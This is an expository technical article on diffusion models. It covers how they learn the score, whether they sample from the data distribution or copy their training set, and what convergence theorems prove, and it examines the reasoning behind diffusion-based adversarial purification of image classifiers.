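# Diffusion models as samplers of their training distribution, and what this means for purification

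## Diffusion models, adversarial examples and the argument for purification

A diffusion model is a generative model, a neural network that produces new images, sounds or other data resembling a collection of examples. Its developers add random noise of many strengths to training images, and the network learns to estimate the noise in each. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time over many steps.

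Diffusion models are also used in computer security to protect image classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". These classifiers fail on images that an attacker has altered very slightly. Adversarial purification uses a generative model to rebuild every incoming image, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt version. The hope that this removes the attacker's alteration rests on the general claim that diffusion models draw new samples from the distribution their training data came from.

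Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the background to that claim. The training examples are a finite number of independent draws from an unknown data distribution, here written p. For photographs, p gives high probability to arrangements of pixels that a camera might plausibly record and next to none to television static. Nobody can draw further examples from p directly, so the modeller fits a network whose outputs follow a distribution close to it. (Loose talk of "the training distribution" can mean either p or the finite training set, which are different things.)

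### Training: adding noise and predicting it

The forward process adds Gaussian noise to an image in T small steps. Step t shrinks the current image by a factor √(1−β_t) and adds fresh noise of variance β_t, where the β_t are small numbers fixed in advance. A run of small Gaussian steps amounts to a single large one, so a noisy image at any level takes one line to compute:

x_t = √α_t·x + √(1−α_t)·ε

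Here x is the clean image, a list of pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1; ε is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers of the same length; and α_t is the product of the factors (1−β_s) for all steps s up to t. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that such models could generate high-quality images, used 1,000 steps, with β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, α_t is about 0.90 after 100 steps, which leaves the image at 95% of its original strength under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. After 1,000 steps, α_t is about 0.00004 and almost nothing of the image remains. Expressing the noise relative to the unscaled image, as σ = √((1−α_t)/α_t), is often more convenient. At step 100, σ is 0.34.

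Each round of training draws an image x from the training set, a step t uniformly at random and a noise vector ε, and combines them by the formula above. The network, written ε_θ, receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at ε. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average squared error

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where E stands for the average over images, steps and noise. One network handles all noise levels. Ho and colleagues derived a weighted version of this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, then dropped the weights because the samples came out better without them. The unweighted loss puts less emphasis on the smallest noise levels, where denoising is easy, and more on the harder cases.

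Minimizing the loss gives a way to estimate the score, even though the loss does not refer to probability densities. If p_t is the distribution of x_t when x follows p, the score at level t is ∇ log p_t(x_t), the gradient of the log-density. It gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its density fastest. Running the noising process backwards requires the score, which cannot be computed directly because p is unknown.

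The noise predictor supplies it. Under squared error, the best guess at an unknown quantity is its average given the available information, so an ideal network outputs E[ε | x_t], the average noise given the noisy image. (It cannot recover the actual noise, since many clean images could have led to the same x_t.) Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves by direct differentiation that this average is the score, up to a known factor. The density p_t is a blend of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible shrunken image √α_t·x. For a single bump, the gradient of the log-density at x_t is (√α_t·x − x_t)/(1−α_t), which by the forward formula equals −ε/√(1−α_t). For the whole blend, the gradient is the average of these terms over all clean images, each weighted by its probability given x_t under Bayes' rule. Hence

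∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E[ε | x_t] / √(1−α_t)

and anyone with a trained noise predictor can divide its output by −√(1−α_t) to get an estimate of the score. Rearranging the forward formula also gives the average clean image behind a noisy one, (x_t − √(1−α_t)·E[ε | x_t])/√α_t. Predicting the noise, predicting the clean image and estimating the score are therefore the same regression problem in different units.

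*Score-Based Diffusion Models via Stochastic Differential Equations* (Tang and Zhao, 2024) derives the same result from the loss function. The ideal loss is the squared distance between the network and the true score, which cannot be computed directly. Expanding the square shows that the denoising loss, rewritten in terms of scores, differs from this ideal loss only by a constant independent of the network, so the same network minimizes both. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) states that, with sufficient data and a large enough network, the minimizer equals the true score for almost every x and t. In practice, training averages over the training set instead of over p.

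### Sampling: from noise to an image

To generate an image, the sampler of Ho and colleagues starts from pure Gaussian noise x_T and works down from t = T to t = 1, computing at each step

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1−α_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1−β_t) + √β_t·z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, or zero at the last step. Every step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, undoes the shrinking and injects a little new randomness. With T = 1,000, one image costs 1,000 evaluations of the network.

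The reason to expect draws from p at the end comes from the continuous version of the process. Song and colleagues let the steps become infinitely small, which turns the forward process into a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term:

dx = −½β(t)·x dt + √β(t) dw

Here w is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of adding independent Gaussian noise. A theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982 supplies the equation for the same process run backwards in time:

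dx = [−½β(t)·x − β(t)·∇ log p_t(x)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

where w̄ is Brownian motion in reversed time and dt is negative. The score is the only unknown in it. If the starting point follows p_T and the score is exact, the state at every level t follows p_t, and at t = 0 it follows p. The guarantee concerns distributions, as Lu stresses: the reverse process passes through the right distribution at every level, but it does not retrace the path by which any particular image became noisy.

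Song and colleagues also derived a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow equation, which passes through the same distributions but is random only in its starting draw. Working samplers of either form depart from the ideal because they start from a standard Gaussian instead of p_T, use a learned score, and take steps of finite size.

### Distances between distributions

Saying that a model samples "approximately" from p requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average, over draws from P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to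 an event that has probability 0 under Q. A small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2).

Neither total variation nor KL divergence accounts for how similar two images look. In Lu's example, two distributions each put all their probability on a different point. However close the points are, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, equals the distance between the points.

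Experimenters mostly report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is related to that last measure. They pass generated and real images through a network trained to recognize objects, summarize the network's internal features for each set by their mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. Most convergence theorems instead bound the total variation or the KL divergence, as Tang and Zhao note, so theoretical and experimental results on closeness to the data may measure different things.

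### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), who propose the purification method *NADD*, write it as x_a = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the alteration. The classifier labels x_a wrongly, although a person would notice no change of content. The attack budget caps the size of δ. An ℓ∞ budget of r lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to r. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a large change in a few pixels leaves less room to change the others.

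The usual perturbation budgets are small. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, tests on it usually allow either an ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, which is eight brightness levels, or an ℓ2 change of up to 0.5. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the common ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

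Attackers find these perturbations by using gradients to increase the classifier's error, whereas training uses them to reduce it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes a standard method called projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back within the budget and repeats. This requires access to the classifier's parameters, which is called the white-box setting. The method almost always succeeds against a classifier with no defence. In one test, AutoAttack, a standard set of such attacks, left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 0% accuracy at the 8/255 budget.

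The established defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples generated during training. It tends to protect against the kinds of attack its developers anticipated but to generalize poorly to others. It also requires retraining the classifier, whereas purification leaves the classifier unchanged.

### The purification recipe

Earlier purifiers used other generative models. Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Later purifiers used energy-based models, which assign each image an unnormalized probability, and moved the suspect image in small random steps towards more probable images.

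*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with a diffusion model in a method called DiffPure. DiffPure combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier as follows.

1. Choose a noise level t*, on a time scale where 0 is the clean image and 1 is pure noise.
2. Noise the suspect image x_a to that level in one step, x(t*) = √α(t*)·x_a + √(1−α(t*))·ε, with a fresh random ε.
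3. Run the reverse process from t* down to 0, with the network's estimate in place of the true score.
4. Give the result to the classifier and report its answer.

Ordinary generation starts the reverse process at t = 1 from pure noise, whereas purification starts it at an intermediate time t*, from a noisy image that still retains much of the input. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for the ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for the ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 on ImageNet. They used values up to 0.5 on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits where the classifier had to detect attributes such as eyeglasses. Their solver takes steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 requires 100 network evaluations per image.

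On the schedule above, t* = 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.34 with pixels between −1 and 1. The 8/255 budget is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise typically changes each pixel by more than five times the largest change the attacker could have made. But t* must be chosen carefully, because Lee and Kim explain that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the content that the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues support the recipe with theorems about both sides of this trade-off.

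Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier trains on adversarial examples, and the defender does not need to know which attack to expect. The output is also random because both the noising and the reverse process draw fresh noise, so two passes over the same input give somewhat different images.

Later methods change the details of this basic procedure. Lee and Kim purify an image several times in a row, gradually changing the amount of noise. Nguyen and colleagues use a faster sampler with 29 steps and correct the image along the way so that it stays close to the input even under heavier noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies the idea to systems that identify people by voice, and also describes a variant that picks a separate t* for each input.

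### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind the recipe appears in the literature mostly in fragments. Put together, it runs:

1. The diffusion model samples approximately from the data distribution.
2. Started from a noised input, it returns a sample of that distribution near the input.
3. The adversarial alteration is not part of that distribution, so it is lost, while the label survives.
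4. The classifier is accurate on that distribution.

Therefore the classifier labels the purified input correctly.

Premise 1, the general claim about generation, comes from the reversal result of Song and colleagues, under which starting from noise and following the score produces a sample from p. Nie and colleagues apply this premise directly to purification, writing that the good quality and diversity of diffusion models "ensure the purified images closely follow the original distribution of clean data".

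Premise 2 is a separate claim, because a purifier does not start where a generator starts. Its starting point depends on an image that somebody else has supplied. Nie and colleagues describe the procedure as conditional sampling, meaning a draw of a clean image x given the adversarial image x_a. The draw has two stages. Noising x_a produces x(t*), and the reverse process then draws a clean image given x(t*). Averaged over the random noise, the result follows

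p(x | x_a) = ∫ p(x | x(t*))·p(x(t*) | x_a) dx(t*)

The noisy image keeps the large shapes and colours of the input, which should keep the output close to the input. How close depends on t*. At t* = 0 the purifier returns x_a unchanged, and at t* = 1 it generates a picture unrelated to x_a.

Premise 3 is the first to concern the attack. Nie and colleagues treat the perturbation as small local structure, which noise removes early, whereas the features that decide the label are global and last longer. The reverse process then replaces the lost detail with detail typical of the data. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point in terms of density, arguing that the reverse process pushes samples towards regions where the data distribution is dense, which are less likely to contain adversarial examples. They write that if the model is well trained, the purified samples "will be from the true data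 distribution".

Premise 4 takes the argument from a clean image to a correct label. Nguyen and colleagues write of an older family of denoising defences that the classifier should predict the right label provided that the denoised images come from the same distribution as its training data. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model and the classifier were trained on the same dataset, so all four premises can refer to the same distribution p. If a defender pairs a classifier with a diffusion model trained on other data, there are two distributions, and the argument needs a further premise to connect them.

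## Which distribution a diffusion model learns

Premise 1 of the purification argument is that a diffusion model samples approximately from the data distribution p. But the model is trained only on a finite set of images drawn from p, and a model that minimized the training loss exactly would generate only those images. Real models generate new images because they don't minimize the loss exactly, and the distribution they sample from depends on how they differ from the exact minimizer.

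### Three distributions

Let y_1, …, y_N be the training images, drawn from the data distribution p. The empirical distribution p̂ gives each of them probability 1/N and every other image probability zero. The learned distribution q is the distribution of images that the trained model produces from fresh noise. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) describes memorization as q lying close to p̂, and generalization as q lying close to p. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that this distinction arises only because p̂ and p differ. If they were nearly the same, a model that copied its training images would sample from p as well as any other model.

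For images they differ a great deal. If p is continuous, the total variation distance between p̂ and p is 1 however large N is, because p gives zero probability to any finite list of exact images. The Wasserstein distance is more lenient. Even so, Buchanan and colleagues, who take p to be a blend of Gaussians in d dimensions, use a lower bound on it of the form C·N^(−2/d), with C a constant. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, and the factor N^(−2/d) is 1 for a single image and 0.993 for the full training set of 50,000. Halving it would take 2^1536 images. (Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, so the true figure should be less extreme.)

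### The optimal denoiser on a finite training set

An ideal denoiser returns the average clean image given the noisy image x_t. When the only possible clean images are the N training images, that average has an explicit formula.

Image y_i produces the noisy image x_t with a Gaussian density proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √α_t·y_i‖² / (2(1−α_t))). All N images are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability that x_t came from y_i is

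w_i(x_t) = exp(−‖x_t − √α_t·y_i‖² / (2(1−α_t))) / Σ_j exp(−‖x_t − √α_t·y_j‖² / (2(1−α_t)))

These weights are a softmax: they are positive, add up to 1, and strongly favour the training images closest to x_t. The best guess at the clean image, and the score that follows from it, are

m(x_t) = Σ_i w_i(x_t)·y_i

s(x_t) = (√α_t·m(x_t) − x_t) / (1−α_t)

The second expression is the empirical score, the exact score of the noised training set. Computing it requires only the training images, not a neural network.

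At the noise levels that purifiers use, one weight is almost always close to 1. Suppose x_t is a noisy copy of y_1, and y_2 is another training image at Euclidean distance D from y_1. Substituting the forward formula into the weights gives

log(w_1/w_2) = D²/(2σ²) + a random term with mean 0 and standard deviation D/σ

DiffPure uses σ = 0.34 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. For two unusually similar images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, D is about 5.5, and at this noise level the logarithm is about 133, give or take 16. The average m(x_t) is therefore practically equal to y_1.

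Sampling with the empirical score returns training images. Anderson's theorem about reversing the noising process holds for any starting distribution, including p̂, so a sampler that follows the empirical score exactly draws from p̂. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the mechanism as positive feedback. Once a partly denoised image lies slightly closer to one shrunken training image than to the others, that image's weight grows and the next step moves further towards it, which increases its weight again. The weights soon concentrate on one training image, and the sampler ends there.

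The earlier result that the minimizer of the loss equals the true score therefore depends heavily on having sufficient data. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), a model with the exact empirical score reproduces its training set unless N grows exponentially with d. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) cites extensive experiments in which such models failed to generalize on image sets of realistic dimension, despite the simpler structure of real images.

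*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the true score has a higher loss on the training set than the empirical score, which produces copies of training images. The difference is exactly the average squared distance between the two scores over noised training images, called the Fisher divergence. For data in well-separated clusters, this difference is at least of order d/(1−α_t) at low noise levels, unless N is exponential in d. Training a flexible enough network for long enough will therefore tend to move it away from the true score.

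### Training time and copying

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, group the explanations for why this rarely happens by whether they rely on the network's limited capacity, the training procedure or the architecture.

Capacity matters in principle. *Provable Separations* proves that the network size needed to represent the empirical score grows with N, whereas the true score can have a compact representation. Buchanan and colleagues tested a related idea on synthetic data from a known mixture of Gaussians. They compared the training loss of the true denoiser with that of a denoiser that memorizes as many images as its parameters can hold. The model size at which the memorizing denoiser's loss became the lower of the two was a very accurate predictor of the size at which trained models switched from generalizing to memorizing.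 But as Marion and Wu point out, the networks in standard use are large enough to memorize their training data, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that training time explains much of the rest. They trained networks on greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels, using 128 to 32,768 training images. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images from each network, measured the FID, and counted the copies. An image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For their standard network of 4 million parameters, the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies first appeared after about 300 steps per training image.

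With 128 images, copying begins after about 128 × 300 = 38,400 steps, well before the samples become good, so no stopping time gives images that are both good and new. By the same rule, copying with 32,768 images begins after about 9.8 million steps, so the model generates good images without copying for about 9.7 million steps. With about 330 images, copying begins at the same time as the samples become good.

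Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so after a given number of steps each network had processed every one of its images the same number of times. Larger training sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size. This ruled out the explanation that copying starts later with more images because the network takes longer to process each one often enough. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, by the same factor.

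Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones. At low noise, the empirical score has a smooth part, close to the true score, and a jagged part that depends on the particular training images. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) analyses the jagged part using kernel regression, a simplified model of training. Around each training image, the empirical score contains a small local field pointing at that image. The time to learn these fields grows at least in proportion to N, while the time to learn the smooth part does not depend on N.

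Favero and colleagues also found the proportional rule in much larger networks. They trained models of about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, the share of outputs that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training the model on 16,384 images at the onset of copying, it had an FID of 5.4 and made no copies. They saw the same pattern in a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion and in a diffusion model for text.

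Marion and Wu think the question of why large models do not memorize is largely settled. In their view, copying on a large dataset would start only after more training than is practical. But there are exceptions. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, cite the text-to-image model Imagen, which sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly although its developers reported no overfitting.

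Avoiding copies does not guarantee that q is close to p. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mathematically for very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training, with N roughly proportional to d. Training passes through three phases. In the first, the network learns a linear approximation to the score, which generalizes. In the second, the learned score develops narrow bumps around the noised training images, which drive the training loss to zero. The sampler almost never encounters these bumps, so it still makes no copies, but elsewhere the score has deteriorated to that of pure noise. In the third, the network reaches the empirical score and the sampler copies training images. Even at its best, such a network generates only a Gaussian approximation to the data. Real networks do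 far better, so their success must depend on something this theory leaves out, such as their architecture.

### What the architecture contributes

A network that stops before copying has learned some smooth function, but many smooth functions fit the training images about equally well. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that which one a network learns depends little on the particular training images. They trained pairs of denoising networks on CelebA subsets with no images in common, then generated images from both, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 training images per network, each network copied its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical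 faces, which resembled nothing in either training set.

This agreement shows that the learned distribution had become almost independent of which faces were in the sample, which means the variance was low. It does not show that the bias was low, because two networks of the same design can converge on the same wrong answer. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this and note that good-looking samples do not show low bias either. They tested for bias on artificial images for which they knew the best possible denoiser. The networks were close to optimal on images made of smooth regions with smooth contours. On other classes, the networks left in patterns that the ideal denoiser would have removed, and these were the same kind of patterns that they use to represent photographs.

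Kamb and Ganguli derived what some of these architectures compute. A convolutional network's output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel (locality), and the network applies the same calculation at every position (weight sharing). They found that the best approximation to the empirical score under these two restrictions is again a softmax-weighted average, except that each patch of the noisy image is compared with training patches from any position, and different patches can converge to different training images. The sampler therefore assembles a mosaic of training patches, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially.

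This formula has one fitted quantity, the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level, and it closely predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional networks. The median r², the share of pixel variation the formula accounted for, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best architecture on each of four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of an image and which most large models now use.

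The mosaics also explain why generated figures sometimes have the wrong number of limbs. Late in sampling, the neighbourhoods are so small that distant parts of a figure no longer influence one another. Such images are very unlikely under p, so an architecture can prevent copying and still lead to a q that differs from p in specific ways.

### Supervision shells and selective underfitting

The explanations so far treat the network as a smoothed version of the empirical score everywhere. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025; not the group that derived the reverse equation) finds that the smoothing happens only in some places.

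Their argument starts from the fact that when d is large, a Gaussian noise vector ε in d dimensions almost always has a length very near √d, because its squared length is a sum of d independent terms that average 1 each. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, and the length typically varies by only about 0.7. Relative to the unscaled image, a noisy copy of y_i therefore lies at a distance of almost exactly σ√d from y_i. At σ = 0.34, this distance is 18.8, give or take about 0.2. At a given noise level, all the noisy copies of y_i lie in a thin spherical shell around it, so the model is trained only on points in the N shells around the training images.

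Song, Kim and colleagues examined these shells for ImageNet, using the compressed image representation that many large models train on. Their noise scale runs from t = 0 for a clean image to t = 1 for pure noise, and differs from the DiffPure schedule above. The shells hardly overlap up to about t = 0.8, so inside a shell one softmax weight is nearly 1 and the empirical score points to the image at the centre.

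They then tracked the sampling path of SiT-XL, a large pretrained image generator, and divided each point's distance from a training image by the shell radius. This ratio stays close to 1 during training, but during sampling it rose above 1 within a few steps. The sampler therefore spends most of its time in regions where the network received no training signal and has to extrapolate. Across four sizes of the same model, larger models matched the empirical score more closely inside the shells and less closely outside them, a pattern they call selective underfitting.

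Whether a diffusion model "memorizes" therefore depends on where its reverse process starts. When Song, Kim and colleagues noised a training image to any level below about t = 0.8 and ran SiT-XL's reverse process from there, they consistently recovered the original image. When started from pure noise, the same model generates new images.

They also tested whether models generalize because of the gaps between the shells. They trained networks to match the empirical score of a small, fixed set of ImageNet images, but varied which noisy images the networks were trained on. Networks trained only on noisy copies of the small set generated new images. When the training also included noisy copies of many other images, with the target still computed from the small set, the networks copied the small set. This happened with every architecture they tried. Architecture still affects how well a network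 extrapolates, since networks with more convolutional layers had a better FID at the same training loss.

A purifier normally starts from a noised copy of its input, rather than from pure noise or a noised training image. If the input differs from the nearest training image by 0.5 per pixel (root mean square), its noised copy at σ = 0.34 lies about √(1 + (0.5/0.34)²) ≈ 1.8 times as far from that training image as the training image's own noised copies do. The purifier's network is therefore extrapolating in this respect too.

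### Novelty and fidelity

"Generalization" has meant two different things in this literature, which Marion and Wu call novelty and fidelity. Novelty means that a model's samples are not copies of its training data, and fidelity means that the samples are of good quality and that their distribution matches p. A model can have high novelty and no fidelity if it outputs pure noise, or the reverse if it copies its training images. Premise 1 requires fidelity, but most of the evidence on copying concerns novelty.

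The usual check for overfitting is to compare performance on training data with performance on held-out data. It does not work here. For any measure of distance d between distributions, the triangle inequality gives

|d(q, test set) − d(q, training set)| ≤ d(training set, test set)

The two sets come from the same distribution, so they are close by measures such as FID, and the right-hand side is small. (The inequality holds for the square root of FID, which is a true distance.) So the two scores must nearly agree whatever the model does. A model that returned its training images would have a training FID of zero and a test FID close to zero. Marion and Wu observed this agreement throughout training on CIFAR-10, even as their models went from generating new images to copying training images.

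An FID computed against a larger reference set can detect copying better. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and compared its outputs with the whole dataset. The FID began to rise when the model started copying its training images. But this works only if the developers have withheld a large share of their data from training.

Marion and Wu also varied the dataset and network sizes. More training data delayed copying and improved the best fidelity reached before copying began. More parameters also improved fidelity but brought copying on sooner, so novelty and fidelity do not depend simply on the ratio of parameters to images. A low training loss did not guarantee a good match to p. In some runs, the distances from the generated images to the training and test sets both fell, rose and fell again, even though the loss was already low when the distances rose. Marion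 and Wu have no explanation for this and did not observe it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

### Dependence on the training images without copying

A model can also depend on its particular training images without copying any of them. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) treats this dependence as a matter of degree and uses it to distinguish memorization from generalization. Two other 2026 papers found this dependence in models that would pass a test for copying.

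Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the comparison between networks with separate training sets and tracked it throughout training, using the face images and network design of Bonnaire and colleagues. They trained 15 networks on different sets of 1,024 faces and generated images from the same noise. The networks' outputs first became more alike, then began to diverge well before the loss on held-out images reached its minimum. Between those two points, the networks were still improving by this standard measure, but their outputs drifted towards features of their own training images. The share of outright copies stayed below 0.1%.

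Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this biased generalization. It qualifies the earlier finding by Favero and colleagues that two networks, each trained on 2,048 faces, stayed nearly identical until copying began. In experiments with artificial data, for which Garnier-Brun and colleagues could compute the exact score, the networks first learned coarse structure, which did not depend on the training sample. They learned fine detail later and relied increasingly on individual training examples for it. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss, as developers commonly do, therefore leaves some of this bias in the model.

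Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, looked for what they call structural memorization, a systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones. They noised both kinds of image to the same level and found that widely used pretrained models reconstructed the training images more accurately, especially at intermediate noise levels. This advantage grew with training time and model size, and it was larger for smaller datasets. It also grew when they divided CIFAR-10 into more classes, leaving fewer training images in each, and gave the model the class as an extra input.

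This comparison resembles purification more closely than most work on memorization does, because a purifier also reconstructs images from noised copies. Developers who test a purifier on the diffusion model's training images will probably overestimate how well it reconstructs new ones.

Kaiser and Kollmann also examined the model's predictions partway through ordinary sampling. These were more similar to training images than to unseen images of the same class. Longer training and larger models widened this gap without making the predictions less similar to the unseen images. At low noise, the predictions were less similar to both kinds of real images than the model's reconstructions of noised photographs were. Sampling from pure noise therefore differs measurably from denoising a noised photograph, and results about one may not hold for the other.

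Memorization can also vary within a single model. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that generalization is uneven across the space of images and derives conditions under which a model memorizes in one region and generalizes in another. A figure for the whole model, such as the fraction of its samples that copy training images, can hide this variation.

### What "samples from the training distribution" can mean

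If "the training distribution" means the finite training set, the claim that a diffusion model samples from it describes a model that has failed by copying its training examples. If it means p, the claim is exact only for a model with the true score, which does not minimize the training loss on a finite set. For photographs, p is also somewhat idealized. Song, Kim and colleagues call the notion of a ground-truth distribution ill-defined for images and leave it aside.

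A well-trained diffusion model, started from pure noise, samples from a learned distribution q. The training images, the architecture and the training procedure together determine q. If there are enough training images and training stops early enough, few samples are copies of training images, and the coarse features of q depend little on which images were in the training set. The fine detail depends on them more. How close q is to p is a separate question. The convergence theorems address it by assuming an accurate score, and experimenters address it by comparing samples with real images.

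## What the convergence theorems prove

Several groups have proved that the learned distribution q is close to the data distribution p if the network's estimate of the score is accurate enough. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2023) proved the standard version. Earlier bounds grew exponentially with the dimension d, largely excluded data in well-separated clusters, or required a score estimate that is accurate at every point, which training does not provide.

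### Assumptions and result

Chen and colleagues use a forward process that multiplies the image by e^(−t) after time t, so α_t = e^(−2t). On this time scale, the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues ends at T ≈ 5.1, and DiffPure's noise level for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 corresponds to t ≈ 0.05. The theorem has three main assumptions.

1. At every noise level, the true score is Lipschitz with constant L: moving a noisy image by a distance r changes its score by at most L·r.
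2. The data have a finite second moment, m² = E‖x‖². Images with bounded pixel values always do.
3. At every noise level that the sampler uses, the average squared error of the learned score s is at most ε_score².

Written out, the third assumption is

E‖s(x_t, t) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² ≤ ε_score², with x_t drawn from p_t

The KL divergence from p to the standard Gaussian γ must also be finite. If the sampler then runs for a time T in steps of length h, with h at most of order 1/L, its output satisfies

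TV(p, q) ≤ C·( e^(−T)·√KL(p, γ) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)·√T + ε_score·√T )

where TV is the total variation distance and C is a universal constant. Taking T of order log(1/ε) and h of order ε²/(L²d) makes the first two terms about ε. The sampler then needs about L²d/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and q is within about ε of p if ε_score is also no larger than about ε.

Apart from smoothness, these assumptions hardly restrict the shape of p. It may have thousands of separate clusters, which usually make sampling intractable. The theorem thus reduces sampling to learning the score. Chen and colleagues point out that the reduction also implies that some scores are hard to estimate, because earlier work had shown that some distributions, including certain mixtures of Gaussians, are computationally hard to learn.

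### Starting point, step size and score

The three terms of the bound correspond to the three ways in which a working sampler departs from the ideal reverse process.

The sampler starts from γ instead of p_T. Applying the same random procedure to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so this error adds at most the initial distance between γ and p_T to the final error. The forward process reduces the KL divergence from γ by a factor of e^(−2T), and the square root of that factor is the e^(−T) in the first term.

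The other two errors enter through a comparison of single steps. During a step of length h, the real and ideal samplers both make a nearly Gaussian move with variance 2h in each coordinate. If the scores they use differ by a vector e, the means of these moves differ by 2he. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is

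‖2he‖² / (4h) = h‖e‖²

The divergences of successive steps add up, so the total is T times the average of ‖e‖². Girsanov's theorem, a result about changing the drift of a random process, makes this exact in continuous time. Because total variation is at most √(KL/2), the bound on it grows with √T.

Part of e is the network's error, which gives the term ε_score·√T. The rest comes from evaluating the score only once per step and holding it fixed while the image keeps moving. In time h the image moves about √(2dh), which can change the true score by L√(2dh). Smaller steps reduce this part but not the network's error.

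The average of ‖e‖² is taken over the positions of the ideal process, which follow p_t at level t. Training minimizes an average over the same kind of points, so the proof can use the error that training controls.

Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026) show in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* that the factor √T is often too pessimistic, because the proof behind it compares whole paths and ignores that later steps can undo early errors. They replace √T in the leading term with a factor that depends only on how hard it is to move probability between the clusters of p, and show that no method using the same inexact scores could do much better in general. If p is a mixture of clusters, the sampler accurately reproduces any statistic whose average is the same in every cluster, but statistics that differ between clusters, such as the share of images in each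 class, can accumulate more error. This fits the observation that diffusion models sometimes produce convincing images in the wrong class proportions.

### Data on a lower-dimensional surface

In pixel space, photographs probably lie close to a surface with far fewer than d dimensions. If p lies exactly on such a surface, the theorem does not apply. The score then grows without limit as the noise vanishes, so no finite L exists, and KL(p, γ) is also infinite.

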